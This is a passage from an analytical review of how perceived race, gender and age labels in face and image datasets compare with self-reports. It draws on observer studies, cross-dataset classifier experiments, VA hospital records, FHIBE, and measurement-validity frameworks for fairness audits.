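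The effect of annotators' identity on their labels can depend on the options they are given. Chen, Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Intergroup Context Moderates the Impact of White Americans’ Identification on Racial Categorization*, found that the number of groups in the task changed how much White Americans' attachment to their own group affected their labels for ambiguous faces. People still tend to choose a single race when they have no list of options. In *How Do Multiracial and Monoracial People Categorize Multiracial Faces?*, Asian, White and multiracial participants could write any label for Asian-White faces, and all three groups tended to write Asian, White or Hispanic.

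These experiments used ambiguous faces, which exaggerates the effect of background on a typical dataset. Feliciano (2016), in *Shades of Race*, used 4,676 online dating profiles of people who described themselves as White, Black, Latino or a combination that included one of these. Twenty-nine students labelled the photographs, with at least seven students per profile, and she estimated how the result depended on who had looked:

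| Majority label | If all observers were men | If all observers were women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 18% | 34% |
| Latino | 45% | 20% |

The probability of a Black label hardly changed with the observers' gender or race. Photographs rated by more Black observers were less likely to be labelled White and more likely to have no agreed single race. Feliciano found no sign that observers favoured or excluded their own group, which fits poorly with the Chicago results. The earlier studies she reviews also disagree. One found that White, Asian and multiracial observers were more likely to place ambiguous people in their own group, while another found no effect of the observer's background.

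The gender difference in the table is large enough to change the make-up of a dataset, but only five of the 29 students were men, so it may reflect the habits of one or two men. The more dependable finding is that observers disagree much more over who is White and who is Latino than over who is Black. If an auditor hires a new team of annotators, most of the labels that change will probably switch between White and Latino.

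According to *Looking the Part*, cues to a person's social status, such as clothes, also affect the race that viewers perceive, and the effect grows as the face becomes more ambiguous. PHASE's cropping hid the background, but a suit or a work uniform could still be visible in the cropped image.

### Do different datasets mean the same thing by "White"?

The members of one research team can all agree on how to label race and still label it differently from another team. Khan and Fu wanted to compare the boundaries between racial categories in four datasets, but no single group of annotators had labelled all four. They therefore trained one classifier on each dataset and used it as a stand-in for that dataset's labelling rules. If two classifiers label the same face differently, perhaps the annotators of the two datasets would have too.

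The datasets were FairFace, LAOFIW, BFW and RFW. FairFace and LAOFIW have one picture per person, while BFW and RFW have several. Khan and Fu used only the four categories that all the datasets share: Black, White, Asian and South Asian. There is no Latino or Middle Eastern category, so the study does not cover some of the hardest distinctions between groups.

In the first experiment, each classifier was trained on 80% of the faces in its own dataset. The table shows the share of faces for which the classifier's prediction matched the published label. Results on the remaining faces in the classifier's own dataset are in bold.

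| Classifier trained on | BFW | FairFace | LAOFIW | RFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BFW** | **90.3%** | 64.1% | 71.4% | 81.1% |
| **FairFace** | 77.9% | **85.7%** | 78.2% | 87.0% |
| **LAOFIW** | 83.0% | 64.4% | **80.9%** | 82.0% |
| **RFW** | 89.5% | 74.8% | 78.1% | **93.0%** |

The BFW classifier's accuracy fell from 90.3% to an average of 72.2% when it was tested on other datasets, and the RFW classifier's fell from 93.0% to 80.8%. Accuracy fell by only about five percentage points for FairFace and LAOFIW. The classifiers' predictions still matched most of the other datasets' labels, so the labels share a core concept of each race.

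The falls reflect more than differences in rules. BFW has 20,000 pictures of only 800 people, and this experiment apparently split them by picture, not by person. The BFW classifier may therefore have been tested on people it was trained on, which would inflate its 90.3% score. Khan and Fu mention repeated pictures as a possible reason for the high scores of the BFW and RFW classifiers on their own datasets. The FairFace classifier also did better on RFW than on FairFace, and the LAOFIW classifier did better on both BFW and RFW than on LAOFIW. If the datasets differed only in their rules, every classifier should do best on its own dataset, so some datasets must contain easier faces.

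The second experiment tried to determine whether the four original classifiers disagreed because the datasets' labeling rules conflicted or because the classifiers were trained on too few faces. A classifier trained on 800 people may mislabel someone unlike any of them, even if the annotators of both datasets would have agreed on the label. Khan and Fu split each dataset into three parts, trained a classifier on each part and had all three label the faces in another dataset. They compared agreement within these trios with agreement among the four original classifiers. If lack of training data caused the disagreement, the trios should have agreed less, since each of their classifiers was trained on only a third of a dataset.

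| Faces to label | Kappa among four classifiers from different datasets | Average kappa within trios from one dataset |
|---|---|---|
| BFW | 0.673 | 0.716 |
| FairFace | 0.549 | 0.596 |
| LAOFIW | 0.709 | 0.776 |
| RFW | 0.727 | 0.746 |

On average, the trios agreed slightly more than the mixed group did, but those from LAOFIW agreed less on every dataset, perhaps because a third of LAOFIW is only about 3,300 faces. Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets have conflicting rules.

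This goes further than the experiment allows. The experiment does show that small training sets are not the whole explanation, but three parts of one dataset share their gaps as well as their rules. If BFW has hardly any Ethiopians, none of its three parts will have many, and all three classifiers may agree on the same wrong guess about an Ethiopian face because they were all trained on too few.

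The differences are also small. On FairFace's faces, kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.549 among the mixed classifiers and 0.596 within the trios. Most of the disagreement therefore remained even when the classifiers had learned from the same annotators' work. Classifiers with less training data make more mistakes, so this comparison understates the role of rules, but it hardly supports the paper's claim that each dataset has a "substantially unique racial system".

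A third experiment showed that the classifiers disagree mostly about certain people. BFW and RFW have several pictures of each person, so if there are 25 pictures of one man, the four classifiers give him 100 labels. If 90 of those labels are White, he scores 0.9. In every racial category, many people scored very high and many others scored low. If occasional bad photographs had caused the disagreement, nearly everyone would have scored a little below 1. Collecting more pictures of the same people therefore won't fix the problem for an auditor.

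### Does high agreement reflect a stereotype?

Khan and Fu next calculated how well the four classifiers agreed on faces from each racial category:

| Published label | BFW | FairFace | LAOFIW | RFW | Average kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Asian | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| South Asian | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.645 |
| White | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.615 |

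White comes last because of the results on BFW and FairFace. On LAOFIW, the classifiers agreed almost as much about White faces as about Black faces. Agreement was lowest on FairFace in all four rows, which again suggests that the choice of pictures strongly affects agreement.

The researchers suspected that the high agreement on Black faces reflected a problem in the datasets, which might contain only a narrow range of Black people, all fitting a common stereotype, and a wider range of White and South Asian people. To test this, they collected pictures of eight ethnic groups by hand, two from each region roughly matching a racial category, and ran the same four classifiers on them.

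| Region | Group with higher agreement | Kappa (faces) | Group with lower agreement | Kappa (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East and Southeast Asia | Korean | 0.96 (34) | Filipino | 0.47 (32) |
| Europe | Icelandic | 0.94 (27) | Sardinian | 0.49 (36) |
| Africa | Gambian | 0.89 (46) | Ethiopian | 0.58 (49) |
| South Asia | Bengali | 0.70 (47) | Balochi | 0.35 (27) |

The standard formula for kappa estimates chance agreement from the labels given within the group, so it would return a value near zero for a group that nearly always gets the same label, as the Koreans presumably did. Khan and Fu do not explain how they avoided this. Their figures would make sense if they set chance agreement at 25%, because there are four categories. In that case, two classifiers agreed on about 97% of Korean faces, 69% of Ethiopian faces and 51% of Balochi faces.

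The samples are small, but the largest contrasts are too large to be due to chance. On the same assumption about chance, the gap of 0.31 between Gambians and Ethiopians is about three standard errors, even if agreement scores vary as much as possible from face to face. The difference between Sardinians (0.49) and Filipinos (0.47) is too small to rank one above the other.

The sources of the pictures are a more serious weakness than the small number of pictures. The researchers used pictures of public figures, festival photographs and travel photography, which differ in lighting, pose and choice of subject. If most of the Ethiopians came from travel pictures and most of the Gambians from football teams, for example, differences in photography could explain part of the gap. The study also compared only two groups per region, chosen because they live far apart, so it can't show how common such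 contrasts are.

If the contrasts are real, stereotypes are one possible cause. Khan and Fu point out that most African Americans descend from people in West or Central Africa, so datasets built mainly from American pictures may include few East Africans. This is plausible, but it attributes the contrasts to unfamiliar faces, an explanation they had played down after the second experiment. It also concerns which pictures the designers collected, and annotators might readily label an Ethiopian as Black if they were shown one.

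For other groups, the list of categories may explain the disagreement. The Balochi live in the west of South Asia, and a classifier with four categories, none of them Middle Eastern, has to label them South Asian, White or something less likely. Annotators given the same categories would probably disagree too, whether or not they held a stereotype of South Asians. Khan and Fu accept that Icelanders may be easy to label because blond hair is rare outside northern Europe and so is a good clue.

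Research with human observers offers some support for the idea of a stereotype. Like the classifiers, observers in Albuquerque and Feliciano's students agreed most about who was Black. Her students relied mainly on skin colour. Dark skin raised the probability of a Black label by 76 percentage points compared with light skin, so this one cue could produce high agreement about people who otherwise look quite different. But when a person had dark skin, thin lips and straight hair, the estimated probability of a Black label was only about half, with the rest divided between Latino and mixed or other. Her students, too, agreed less when a person had only some of the features they associated with a group.

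The classifiers' results do not show how far annotators share this habit. The classifiers were given only an aligned, cropped face, while the original annotators may have seen clothes or surroundings. Even in their own datasets, the classifiers failed to reproduce 7% to 19% of the labels. To test this directly, researchers could show the same Ethiopian and Gambian photographs to annotators in several countries, with each dataset's list of options, and count how many East Africans the datasets contain. Until someone does this, a low error rate for "Black" faces in these four datasets is weak evidence that a system works for Ethiopians.

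## How closely do perceived labels match what people say about themselves?

Even labels that annotators agree on need checking against self-reports. The largest check on race comes from US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals and clinics, where a registration clerk or clinician judged each patient's race by observation until 2003. The department then began asking patients their race because a new federal standard preferred self-identification. Sohn, Zhang and colleagues (2006), in *Transition to the new race/ethnicity data collection standards*, compared patients' 2004 answers with the labels staff had entered for the same people between 1997 and 2002.

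The table below is a confusion matrix for 966,152 of these patients. Each row shows how staff had labelled the patients who gave a particular answer. The table combines Hispanic White and Hispanic Black patients, who were in separate categories in the records.

| Patient's own answer | Patients | Staff label: White | Black | Hispanic | American Indian or Alaska Native | Asian or Pacific Islander |
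|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **White** | 730,331 | 97.6% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| **Black** | 177,541 | 5.4% | 94.0% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| **Hispanic** | 41,796 | 11.9% | 1.8% | 86.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| **American Indian or Alaska Native** | 3,459 | 58.2% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 31.8% | 0.7% |
| **Asian or Pacific Islander** | 13,025 | 47.3% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 0.4% | 35.3% |

Staff labels matched the answers of 95.1% of patients, with a kappa of 0.87. The match rate is high mainly because 94% of the patients were White or Black. It would still have been 94.5% if staff had mislabelled every American Indian, Alaska Native, Asian and Pacific Islander patient. The merged Hispanic row also hides frequent mislabelling of patients who called themselves both Hispanic and Black. Staff had labelled only 27% of these 2,466 patients that way, with 48% labelled Hispanic White and 22% just Black.

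Of the patients whom staff labelled Asian or Pacific Islander, 87% gave the same answer themselves. But an auditor who selected patients by that label would have found only about a third of those who called themselves Asian or Pacific Islander. The label for American Indians and Alaska Natives missed a larger share of its group and was wrong more often, since 41% of the patients who had it called themselves White.

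The 35% match for Asians and Pacific Islanders is probably too low. Sohn and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of VA records with a survey of veterans, which found matches of 75.5% for Asians and 69.6% for Pacific Islanders. Mistakes in the new self-reports could account for much of the difference. Staff apparently took 6,160 Asian or Pacific Islander patients for White, but White patients were so numerous that wrongly entering 0.8% of them as Asian or Pacific Islander in the self-reports would produce all of these cases. Patients' recorded answers hardly ever changed between visits, which suggests few random slips, but a mistake that the system copied from one visit to the next would look just as consistent.

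The comparison also leaves out many of the people whom observers find hardest to label. Only 39% of the VA's patients in 2004 had a usable self-report. The table excludes 7,347 patients who chose several races and 14,430 Hispanic patients whose answers did not fit the old categories. Patients of mixed race seem to have been especially reluctant to answer. They made up 0.7% of patients with a recorded race, but 3.2% of VA patients in a 2001 national survey.

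### A survey with no observers

*Using "Socially Assigned Race" to Probe White Advantages in Health Status* (Jones, Truman and colleagues, 2008) uses answers from 34,775 people in a 2004 telephone survey covering seven US states and the District of Columbia. Interviewers asked them for their own race and ethnicity, and then "How do other people usually classify you in this country?"

| Own identity | Respondents | Others see them as the same group | Others see them as White |
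|---|---|---|---|
| White | 26,373 | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Black | 5,246 | 96.3% | 0.4% |
| Asian | 267 | 77.0% | not reported |
| Hispanic | 1,528 | 63.0% | 26.8% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 321 | 35.9% | 47.6% |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 34 | 35.1% | not reported |
| More than one race | 406 | not an option | 59.5% |

The telephone survey measured the race that respondents believed others assigned to them, so these figures compare that belief with self-identified race. No observer classified the respondents, although *Use of race, ethnicity, and ancestry data in health research* (Lu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) describes the figures as agreement between self-identified and observer-identified race. The review *Socially-assigned race and health* separates the race people believe others assign to them from the race an interviewer records. Respondents could draw on years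 of encounters, including some with people who knew their names or families, but they could also be wrong about what strangers think.

The Pacific Islander figure is too uncertain to cite on its own. It is based on ten people out of 34, with weights to make the sample representative, and its margin of error runs from roughly 12% to 58%. The figure for American Indians is more credible because it agrees with the VA records. In both sources, about a third of the group matched, and the largest share of the rest were seen as White. The 77% for Asians is close to the figure in the earlier VA comparison, which is another reason to doubt the 35% in the table of staff labels.

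Agreement also depends on the country. Lu and colleagues report that interviewers' labels matched respondents' answers for 61% of people in a project covering several Latin American countries, and for 75% in a Brazilian survey. White respondents again had the highest agreement. Where many people have mixed ancestry and the categories lack clear boundaries, even an interviewer who meets someone in person often chooses a different category than that person does.

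Some mismatches arise because people change their own answers. According to Lu and colleagues, 6.1% of respondents in an analysis of US census data gave a different race in 2010 than in 2000. In a survey of American adolescents, 12% gave one race at home and another at school. Of the people who reported several races in the 2000 census, only 40% did so again in a follow-up survey. No annotator could reliably match answers that people did not repeat themselves. The VA comparison has this problem too, because staff entered their labels two to seven years before the patients answered.

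### From a clinic to a photograph

Labels based on photographs should on the whole produce more mismatches than the VA clinics did, because an annotator who sees only a cropped face has less information than a clinic clerk. The clerk met the patient in person, heard them talk, and presumably had their name. Lu and colleagues point out that an accent or a way of speaking can affect the race that an observer records, and the observers in Albuquerque relied heavily on names.

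There are reasons to expect the opposite in some cases. A busy clerk may have entered "White" without much thought, while an annotator is paid to look at each image. The patients were also unusual: 95% of those with both kinds of label were men, and three quarters were at least 55 years old. The VA's list also had no Middle Eastern category. An Egyptian American man counts as a match in the VA records if staff labelled him White and he ticked "White" on the form. With FairFace's list, he might call himself Middle Eastern and an annotator might choose Latino. The VA's confusion matrix therefore can't be used as a correction table for an image dataset.

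Psychologists have paired photographs with what the people in them said about their background. For *The India Face Set* (Lakshmi, Wittenbrink and colleagues, 2021), volunteers in Delhi wore identical grey T-shirts for standardised portraits. The researchers edited out most jewellery and replaced the background with plain white. They mixed 142 Indian faces with 142 White American ones and showed each participant eight of these faces, with a list of eight races that included Indian, Chinese, Japanese and other Asian. The final sample had 878 Indian and 900 White American participants.

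Each group of participants was significantly better at identifying faces from its own country. Lakshmi and colleagues found that participants saw faces from their own group as more typical of that group, which statistically accounted for their higher accuracy. A dataset labelled mostly by Americans will therefore probably contain more mistakes about Indians than one labelled in India, even if the American annotators agree with each other. The result is cleaner because the portraits were standardised, whereas in ordinary pictures a sari or a street sign could help an American recognise an Indian face.

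Perceived labels match self-reports least often for people of mixed race. In *Chicago Face Database*, Ma, Kantner and Wittenbrink (2020) published portraits of 88 Americans who identified as multiracial, partly because earlier experiments had relied on computer-blended faces. They write that in their own previous work, sometimes only 20% of viewers categorised a biracial face as biracial, and that an average of 60% would be fairly high. FairFace has no "mixed" option, so its annotators could not match the self-report of someone who identifies as multiracial.

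### Gender: high accuracy and total failure

Perceived gender labels can have high overall accuracy even if they are wrong for every member of a small group. In a hypothetical sample of 10,000 people, 60 are trans men or trans women and 40 are non-binary. Observers choose the right label for 99% of the other 9,900 people, half of the trans men and women, and none of the non-binary people. They are right about 9,801 + 30 + 0 = 9,831 people, so their overall accuracy is 98.3%. Labelling all 100 trans and non-binary people correctly would raise it by only 0.7 percentage points.

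A form or system that offers only "female" and "male" cannot label any non-binary person correctly. Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker showed this for commercial services in *How Computers See Gender* (2019), using Instagram photographs with hashtags such as "transman" or "nonbinary". The services did worse on trans people than on other men and women, and misclassified every non-binary person. A hashtag is a form of self-report, though people who post under one may not be typical of their group.

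Many datasets include too few non-binary people, if any, to reveal the problem. UTKFace, which contains about 24,000 faces labeled with perceived age, race and gender, has no data for non-binary people, as *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (2022) notes. Asking people their gender helps only if enough non-binary people take part. In Casual Conversations, the video dataset with self-reported gender, 0.1% of the 3,011 participants chose "Other", or about three people. Failing on all three would lower a classifier's overall accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points.

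Trans people are even harder to find in such data. Participants in Casual Conversations could answer "Male", "Female" or "Other", or decline, so a trans woman who answered "Female" is grouped with the other women who gave that answer. This respects her answer, but auditors can't calculate a separate error rate for trans women. The Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), a collection of photographs that Sony AI published with people's pronouns, has the same limitation.

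FHIBE does show whose gender a model is likely to get wrong. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) used it to test two older models that link images with text, CLIP and BLIP-2. CLIP had to choose among 16 descriptions related to gender, and it assigned a gender-neutral one to 69% of people with the pronouns "he/him" and 38% of those with "she/her". Its errors were most common when people's hair was unconventional for their gender, such as long hair on a man. BLIP-2 got pronouns wrong five times as often for people who use "she/her" as for people who use "he/him".

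These are inferred labels, and human annotators may not make the same mistakes. But people also infer gender from hair, which MIAP's guidelines were meant to counter. If annotators rely on the same cues as CLIP, they will mainly mislabel people who dress or wear their hair unconventionally. Trans and non-binary people are probably overrepresented in that group.

### Apparent and real age

Age is a number that people normally know about themselves, so the size of an observer's error matters as well as how often errors occur. Suppose annotators' guesses are off by five years on average, with errors that follow a bell curve centered on zero. If ages are evenly spread, about 47% of people will end up in the wrong ten-year band. The same guesses would put only about 12% of people aged 25 to 65 outside FACET's middle group, which spans those 40 years. Equally skilled annotators can therefore produce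 acceptable labels for "working age" but much less reliable ones for "30 to 39".

People in the lowest age band can only be mistaken for older, and people in the highest only for younger. Unsure annotators also tend to guess nearer the middle of the range, overestimating the ages of young adults and underestimating those of old people. The group labeled "over 70" will therefore consist largely of people who look their age or older, while 72-year-olds who look younger will be in the band below. A system that fails on people who look very old may then appear to fail on old people in general.

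Researchers can measure these errors directly with APPA-REAL, a 2017 dataset of about 7,600 photographs. It includes each person's real age and, on average, 38 viewers' guesses per photograph. Averaging the guesses removes most of the variation between viewers, but not any error they share. If years of outdoor work have aged a 45-year-old fisherman's skin, all 38 viewers may put him in his fifties, and their average will be too high.

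### Datasets that ask the people themselves

The Casual Conversations dataset used participants' own statements of their age and gender instead of having observers guess. *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues, 2021) describes its 45,186 videos, each about a minute long, of paid actors aged 18 or over chatting about various topics. They were recorded in Atlanta, Houston, Miami, New Orleans and Richmond. The dataset has no race labels because Hazirbas and colleagues considered observers' labels for ethnicity too inaccurate.

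Meta's second version covers more countries, and FHIBE covers more still. Xiang and colleagues compared the three:

| | Casual Conversations | Casual Conversations v2 | FHIBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 3,011 | 5,567 | 1,981 |
| **Images or videos** | 45,186 | 26,467 | 10,318 |
| **Africa** | 0% | 0% | 45% |
| **Asia and Oceania** | 0% | 50% | 41% |
| **Latin America and Caribbean** | 0% | 43% | 4% |
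| **Europe** | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| **North America** | 100% | 8% | 6% |
| **Visual diversity score** | 29 | 42 | 70 |

FHIBE records self-reported ancestry, whereas other datasets label race. According to the supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, participants chose one or more of five world regions and could add subregions such as Western Africa or Southern Asia. They also reported their age when the picture was taken and chose from six pronoun options, including "none of the above" and "prefer not to say". Xiang and colleagues preferred ancestry to race because racial categories differ between countries, and pronouns to gender identity because people are more likely to disclose pronouns publicly. Sony AI had annotators mark features such as head position and body outline, but not race or ethnicity.

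Ancestry does not reliably indicate race. A Black woman from Atlanta might choose Africa, Northern America or both. A White neighbour whose family has lived in Georgia for two centuries might also choose Northern America, as might a member of the Cherokee Nation. FHIBE can show whether a system works worse for people of African ancestry, but an auditor who needs results for Black Americans would have to guess which participants belong in that group.

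The participants were not a random sample of any population. Recruiting companies had to test their English, and participants had to answer at least two of three multiple-choice questions correctly. According to *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), residents of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington could not take part, nor could people in mainland China or in countries under US sanctions. Almost three quarters of the images come from lower-middle-income countries and only 0.3% from low-income ones. There are few older participants.

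Paying people for pictures of themselves also attracted fraud. If a man submits a stranger's photograph and fills in her age and ancestry, the dataset lists his guess as a self-report. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 suspicious images, then took a random sample of 400 of the remaining 2,017 people and searched for their pictures by hand. They found pictures of 14 people (3.5%) online and removed these as well. At the same rate, more than 50 doubtful cases could remain among the people they did not sample, although a picture found online may still show the person who submitted it.

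The suspicious pictures more often showed older people, people with lighter skin and people with ancestry in Europe, the Americas or Oceania. Xiang and colleagues suspect that money was the reason, since recruiters paid more for groups that were hard to find, such as older people. False self-reports may therefore be most common in the groups with the fewest people in FHIBE. The team checked visible traits such as hair colour, but Hutiri and Hoag state that it accepted self-reported age and pronouns because it could not verify them.

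Collecting the images cost about $308,500, and quality checks, legal services and the data platform cost another $450,000. The total is roughly $74 per published image, or $383 per person, not counting the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. Much of the money went on images that were never published, since the team collected 28,703 and published 10,318. A university group could hardly afford to repeat this for every country or kind of picture it wanted to test.

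Like other datasets built on self-reports, FHIBE has rather uniform pictures. People tend to stand near the camera, in the middle of the frame, with most of the body visible. On a measure of visual variety, where higher means more varied, FHIBE scored 70, compared with 94 for FACET and 151 for MIAP, which both use web pictures. Casual Conversations scored 29, and its second version mostly shows heads and shoulders indoors. On many tasks, models did better on FHIBE than on web pictures.

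Some disagreements between datasets remained even with better labels. Systems that detect people in pictures were more accurate for darker skin in FHIBE and for lighter skin in FACET. For one of the detectors, Xiang and colleagues found that the gap in FHIBE was no longer statistically significant when they considered only pictures in which most of the body was visible. People's poses and whether they were partly hidden explained most of that gap.

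FHIBE contains photographs of people from 81 countries and areas, along with their self-reported gender and region of ancestry. It would be well suited to testing perceived labels, since a researcher could ask annotators to judge both attributes from the photographs and count the mismatches. However, the datasheet prohibits users from inferring the gender, race or ethnicity of the people pictured. This rule protects participants from being categorised by strangers, but it apparently also prevents outside researchers from measuring how often perceived labels are wrong.

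## Is perceived identity the right thing for an audit to measure?

An auditor has to decide what she wants to measure before she can tell whether a mismatch between a perceived label and a self-report is an error.

Social scientists make that decision in stages. Adcock and Collier (2002), in *Measurement Validity*, urged political scientists to separate disputes about concepts from disputes about measurement. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapted their framework to evaluations of generative AI. The framework starts with the background concept, which is everything people understand by a word. A researcher narrows this to one explicit definition, the systematized concept, then designs instruments, such as annotation guidelines and voting rules, to produce the measurements.

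Suppose a chain of shops in Chicago uses software, trained on security guards' past decisions, to flag customers for guards to watch. An auditor wants to know whether the software singles out Black customers. The background concept "Black" covers ancestry, a sense of belonging, the answer someone gives on a census form, skin colour and the way strangers treat someone. She might narrow it to "a customer whom most guards in these shops would take to be Black at first sight". Her instrument could be the votes of 20 guards who look at full-length photographs and choose from a list of options.

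Someone who objects that being Black is not a matter of appearance is disputing her definition, and better annotators would not settle that dispute. If the objection is instead that the photographs are too dark, she can take new ones.

According to Wallach and colleagues, machine learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, define a stereotype only in general terms. The crowd workers who helped build them had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counted as a stereotype.

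FairFace may have the same problem, since it does not report the question its annotators answered. Similar questions could get different answers. An annotator who recognises a light-skinned actor, and knows that he calls himself Black, might answer "Black" to "What race is this person?" but "White" to "What race would most people take this person for?"

### Testing the label "perceived Black"

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought seven criteria of construct validity to fairness research. The table applies them to the label "perceived Black" in the shop audit.

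| Criterion | Question | What the auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| **Face validity** | Do the labels look plausible? | Whether a sample contains obvious mistakes |
| **Content validity** | Do they cover the whole concept and nothing else? | Whether annotators see what guards see, such as clothes and posture, but not customers' names |
| **Convergent validity** | Do they match an established measure of the same concept? | Whether guards who met the customers in person chose the same labels |
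| **Discriminant validity** | Do they differ from measures of other things? | Whether annotators tend to call people in badly lit pictures Black |
| **Predictive validity** | Do they predict related facts that played no part in the labelling? | Whether customers labelled Black report more police stops |
| **Hypothesis validity** | Do they support well-founded hypotheses about the concept? | Whether people who identify as Black but look White to observers report less discrimination from strangers |
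| **Consequential validity** | What happens when people use the labels? | Who could obtain the labels, and what else they could do with them |

Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, and Wallach and colleagues add that researchers must check it again in each new context. Labels that are valid for shops in Chicago may be less valid for shops in São Paulo.

Face validity is the weakest check, because an auditor who shares the annotators' stereotypes will find their labels plausible. Convergent validity is a more demanding test, but its result depends on what the labels are compared with. Self-reports measure a different concept, so a mismatch with them may come from the definition, the procedure or both. Agreement with another dataset labelled by similar crowd workers could be falsely reassuring. Jacobs and Wallach make this point about COMPAS, software that US courts use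 to score defendants' risk of reoffending. COMPAS uses arrests as a proxy for crimes, and its scores would probably agree with those of other models that do the same.

Whether clothing should affect a race label depends on how the label is defined. If guards are quicker to see a man as Black when he wears a work uniform, an accurate label for what guards perceive should reflect that. But the gap between Black and White customers will then partly be a gap between poorer and richer customers, and the auditor will have to record clothing separately to distinguish the two.

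Jacobs and Wallach prefer that people report their own race and gender, because this limits harmful errors. They call inferring these traits "fraught" even when researchers test the labels carefully. Their warning about harm is serious, but by their own criteria, self-reports have poor content validity if an audit is meant to measure the race or gender a guard perceived.

### The argument for perceived labels

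The argument for using perceived labels is that people who discriminate often act on how they see someone, and an audit should group people by whatever the discrimination depends on. If both premises hold in a particular case, the perceived label is the right one.

In encounters between strangers, people clearly act on what they see. A guard who follows a customer around a shop does not know how she identifies. But some discrimination does not depend on anyone seeing the person affected. Jacobs and Wallach describe models that US healthcare providers use to choose patients for extra care. The models use a patient's predicted cost as a measure of need. Patients with poor access to care cost less even when they are just as ill, which put Black patients at a disadvantage. Only 18% of the patients selected by one such model were Black. Access to care depends on many things besides a patient's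 appearance, such as where they live and what they can afford.

Even when discrimination depends on perceived identity, that may also not be the right way for an audit to group people. Suppose the shop software flags 30% of customers whom guards would see as Black and 10% of everyone else. Suppose also that guards would see as Black 80 of every 100 customers who identify as Black, and none of the customers who don't. The software then flags 24 of those 80 and 2 of the other 20, so it flags 26% of customers who identify as Black and 10% of those who don't. The disparity is 20 percentage points by perceived label and 16 by self-report.

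Both figures are correct. The larger one measures what happens to people who look Black to guards, and an engineer would need it to find out what the software learned from the guards. The smaller one measures how Black customers fare as a group, which a civil rights organisation might want to know.

### Several dimensions of race

Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that race has several dimensions and that researchers should choose the one that fits the outcome they are studying. They adapted this list from the sociologist Wendy Roth:

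| Dimension | How researchers usually record it | Outcomes it may suit |
|---|---|---|
| **Racial identity** | Open question about how people identify | Voting, political mobilisation, choice of where to live |
| **Racial self-classification** | Fixed options on a form | Population change, disease rates |
| **Observed race, from appearance** | Observer's judgement at first sight | Racial profiling, discrimination in public places |
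| **Observed race, from interaction** | Observer's judgement after hearing an accent or learning a surname | Discrimination at work and in housing |
| **Reflected race** | Question about what race others take the person for | Discrimination as the person experiences it |
| **Phenotype** | Skin colour, hair, shape of eyes, nose and lips | Discrimination, socioeconomic gaps |

Most image datasets record race as observers judge it from appearance. An auditor who uses them to study housing discrimination may miss people whom landlords reject after hearing an accent on the phone. Hanna and colleagues warn that a poorly chosen measure can lead researchers to underestimate a disparity.

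The list is a guide to what might work, but researchers still have to test each choice. For example, Hanna and colleagues connect observed race with socioeconomic gaps. But they also cite Howell and Emerson, who compared five ways of measuring race and found that self-identified race in five categories explained more of the inequality in income, housing and health in the United States. Hanna and colleagues recommend collecting several measures where possible.

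In the field's most famous dispute, it is unclear which dimension of race the labels recorded. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool, wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than White ones. Its reporters took each defendant's race from sheriff's office records in Broward County, Florida. When Hanna and colleagues asked one of the reporters how the office had classified people, he did not know. By then, some 700 publications had cited the article. The race listed in a US police record may be the person's own answer, an officer's impression or an entry copied from state records.

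### Perceived by whom?

A perceived label always depends on an observer, and the observer who matters is often the person who might discriminate, as Dong and Wang point out. They give the example of a woman called Alex. A recruiter who reads her application may take her for a man, while one who interviews her will take her for a woman. Her gender identity is the same in both cases, but an audit of CV screening needs the gender perceived from her name, and an audit of interviews needs the gender perceived from her appearance.

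Perceived identity also depends on who is reading. "Juan" is a man's name to a Spanish speaker, but in a list of romanised names from mainland China it may represent a character common in women's names. Dong and Wang therefore recommend collecting labels from people like those who make the decisions, for instance by surveying recruiters about names or CVs. This would cost more than hiring crowd workers. An auditor could limit the expense by having recruiters and crowd workers label the same sample, and paying for more recruiters only if the two groups' answers differ substantially.

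When a model makes the decision, whose perceptions the labels should record depends on how the model learned. The shop software learned from guards, so labels from similar guards should capture much of what shaped its training data. Other models may rely on patterns that no human observer would notice. Dong and Wang cite research by Meister and colleagues, who found that features such as background colours predicted gender in image datasets even after the person had been removed from the picture. If a system rejects more women because of such a pattern, auditors can use perceived labels to detect the disparity, but not to show that the system rejected applicants because they looked like women.

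### Objections to the categories themselves

Benthall and Haynes (2018), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, object to racial categories themselves, not only to inaccurate labels. They regard race as a system of ranks and write that "there is nothing fair about racial categories". In their account, society assigns people to races and then segregates them by neighbourhood, school and job. The segregated groups end up with unequal lives, which makes the categories seem natural. An auditor who sorts faces into Black and White repeats the first step of this cycle by assigning people to races, whatever her intentions.

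They support this with the history of the categories. In 1922, the US Supreme Court upheld the denial of citizenship to Takao Ozawa, who was born in Japan, because he was not Caucasian. A year later it ruled against Bhagat Singh Thind, who was born in India, because he was Caucasian but not White. The Court had changed its test, and it excluded both men. Listing "White" in a dataset as a trait, like height, hides the fact that people with power drew the category's boundaries.

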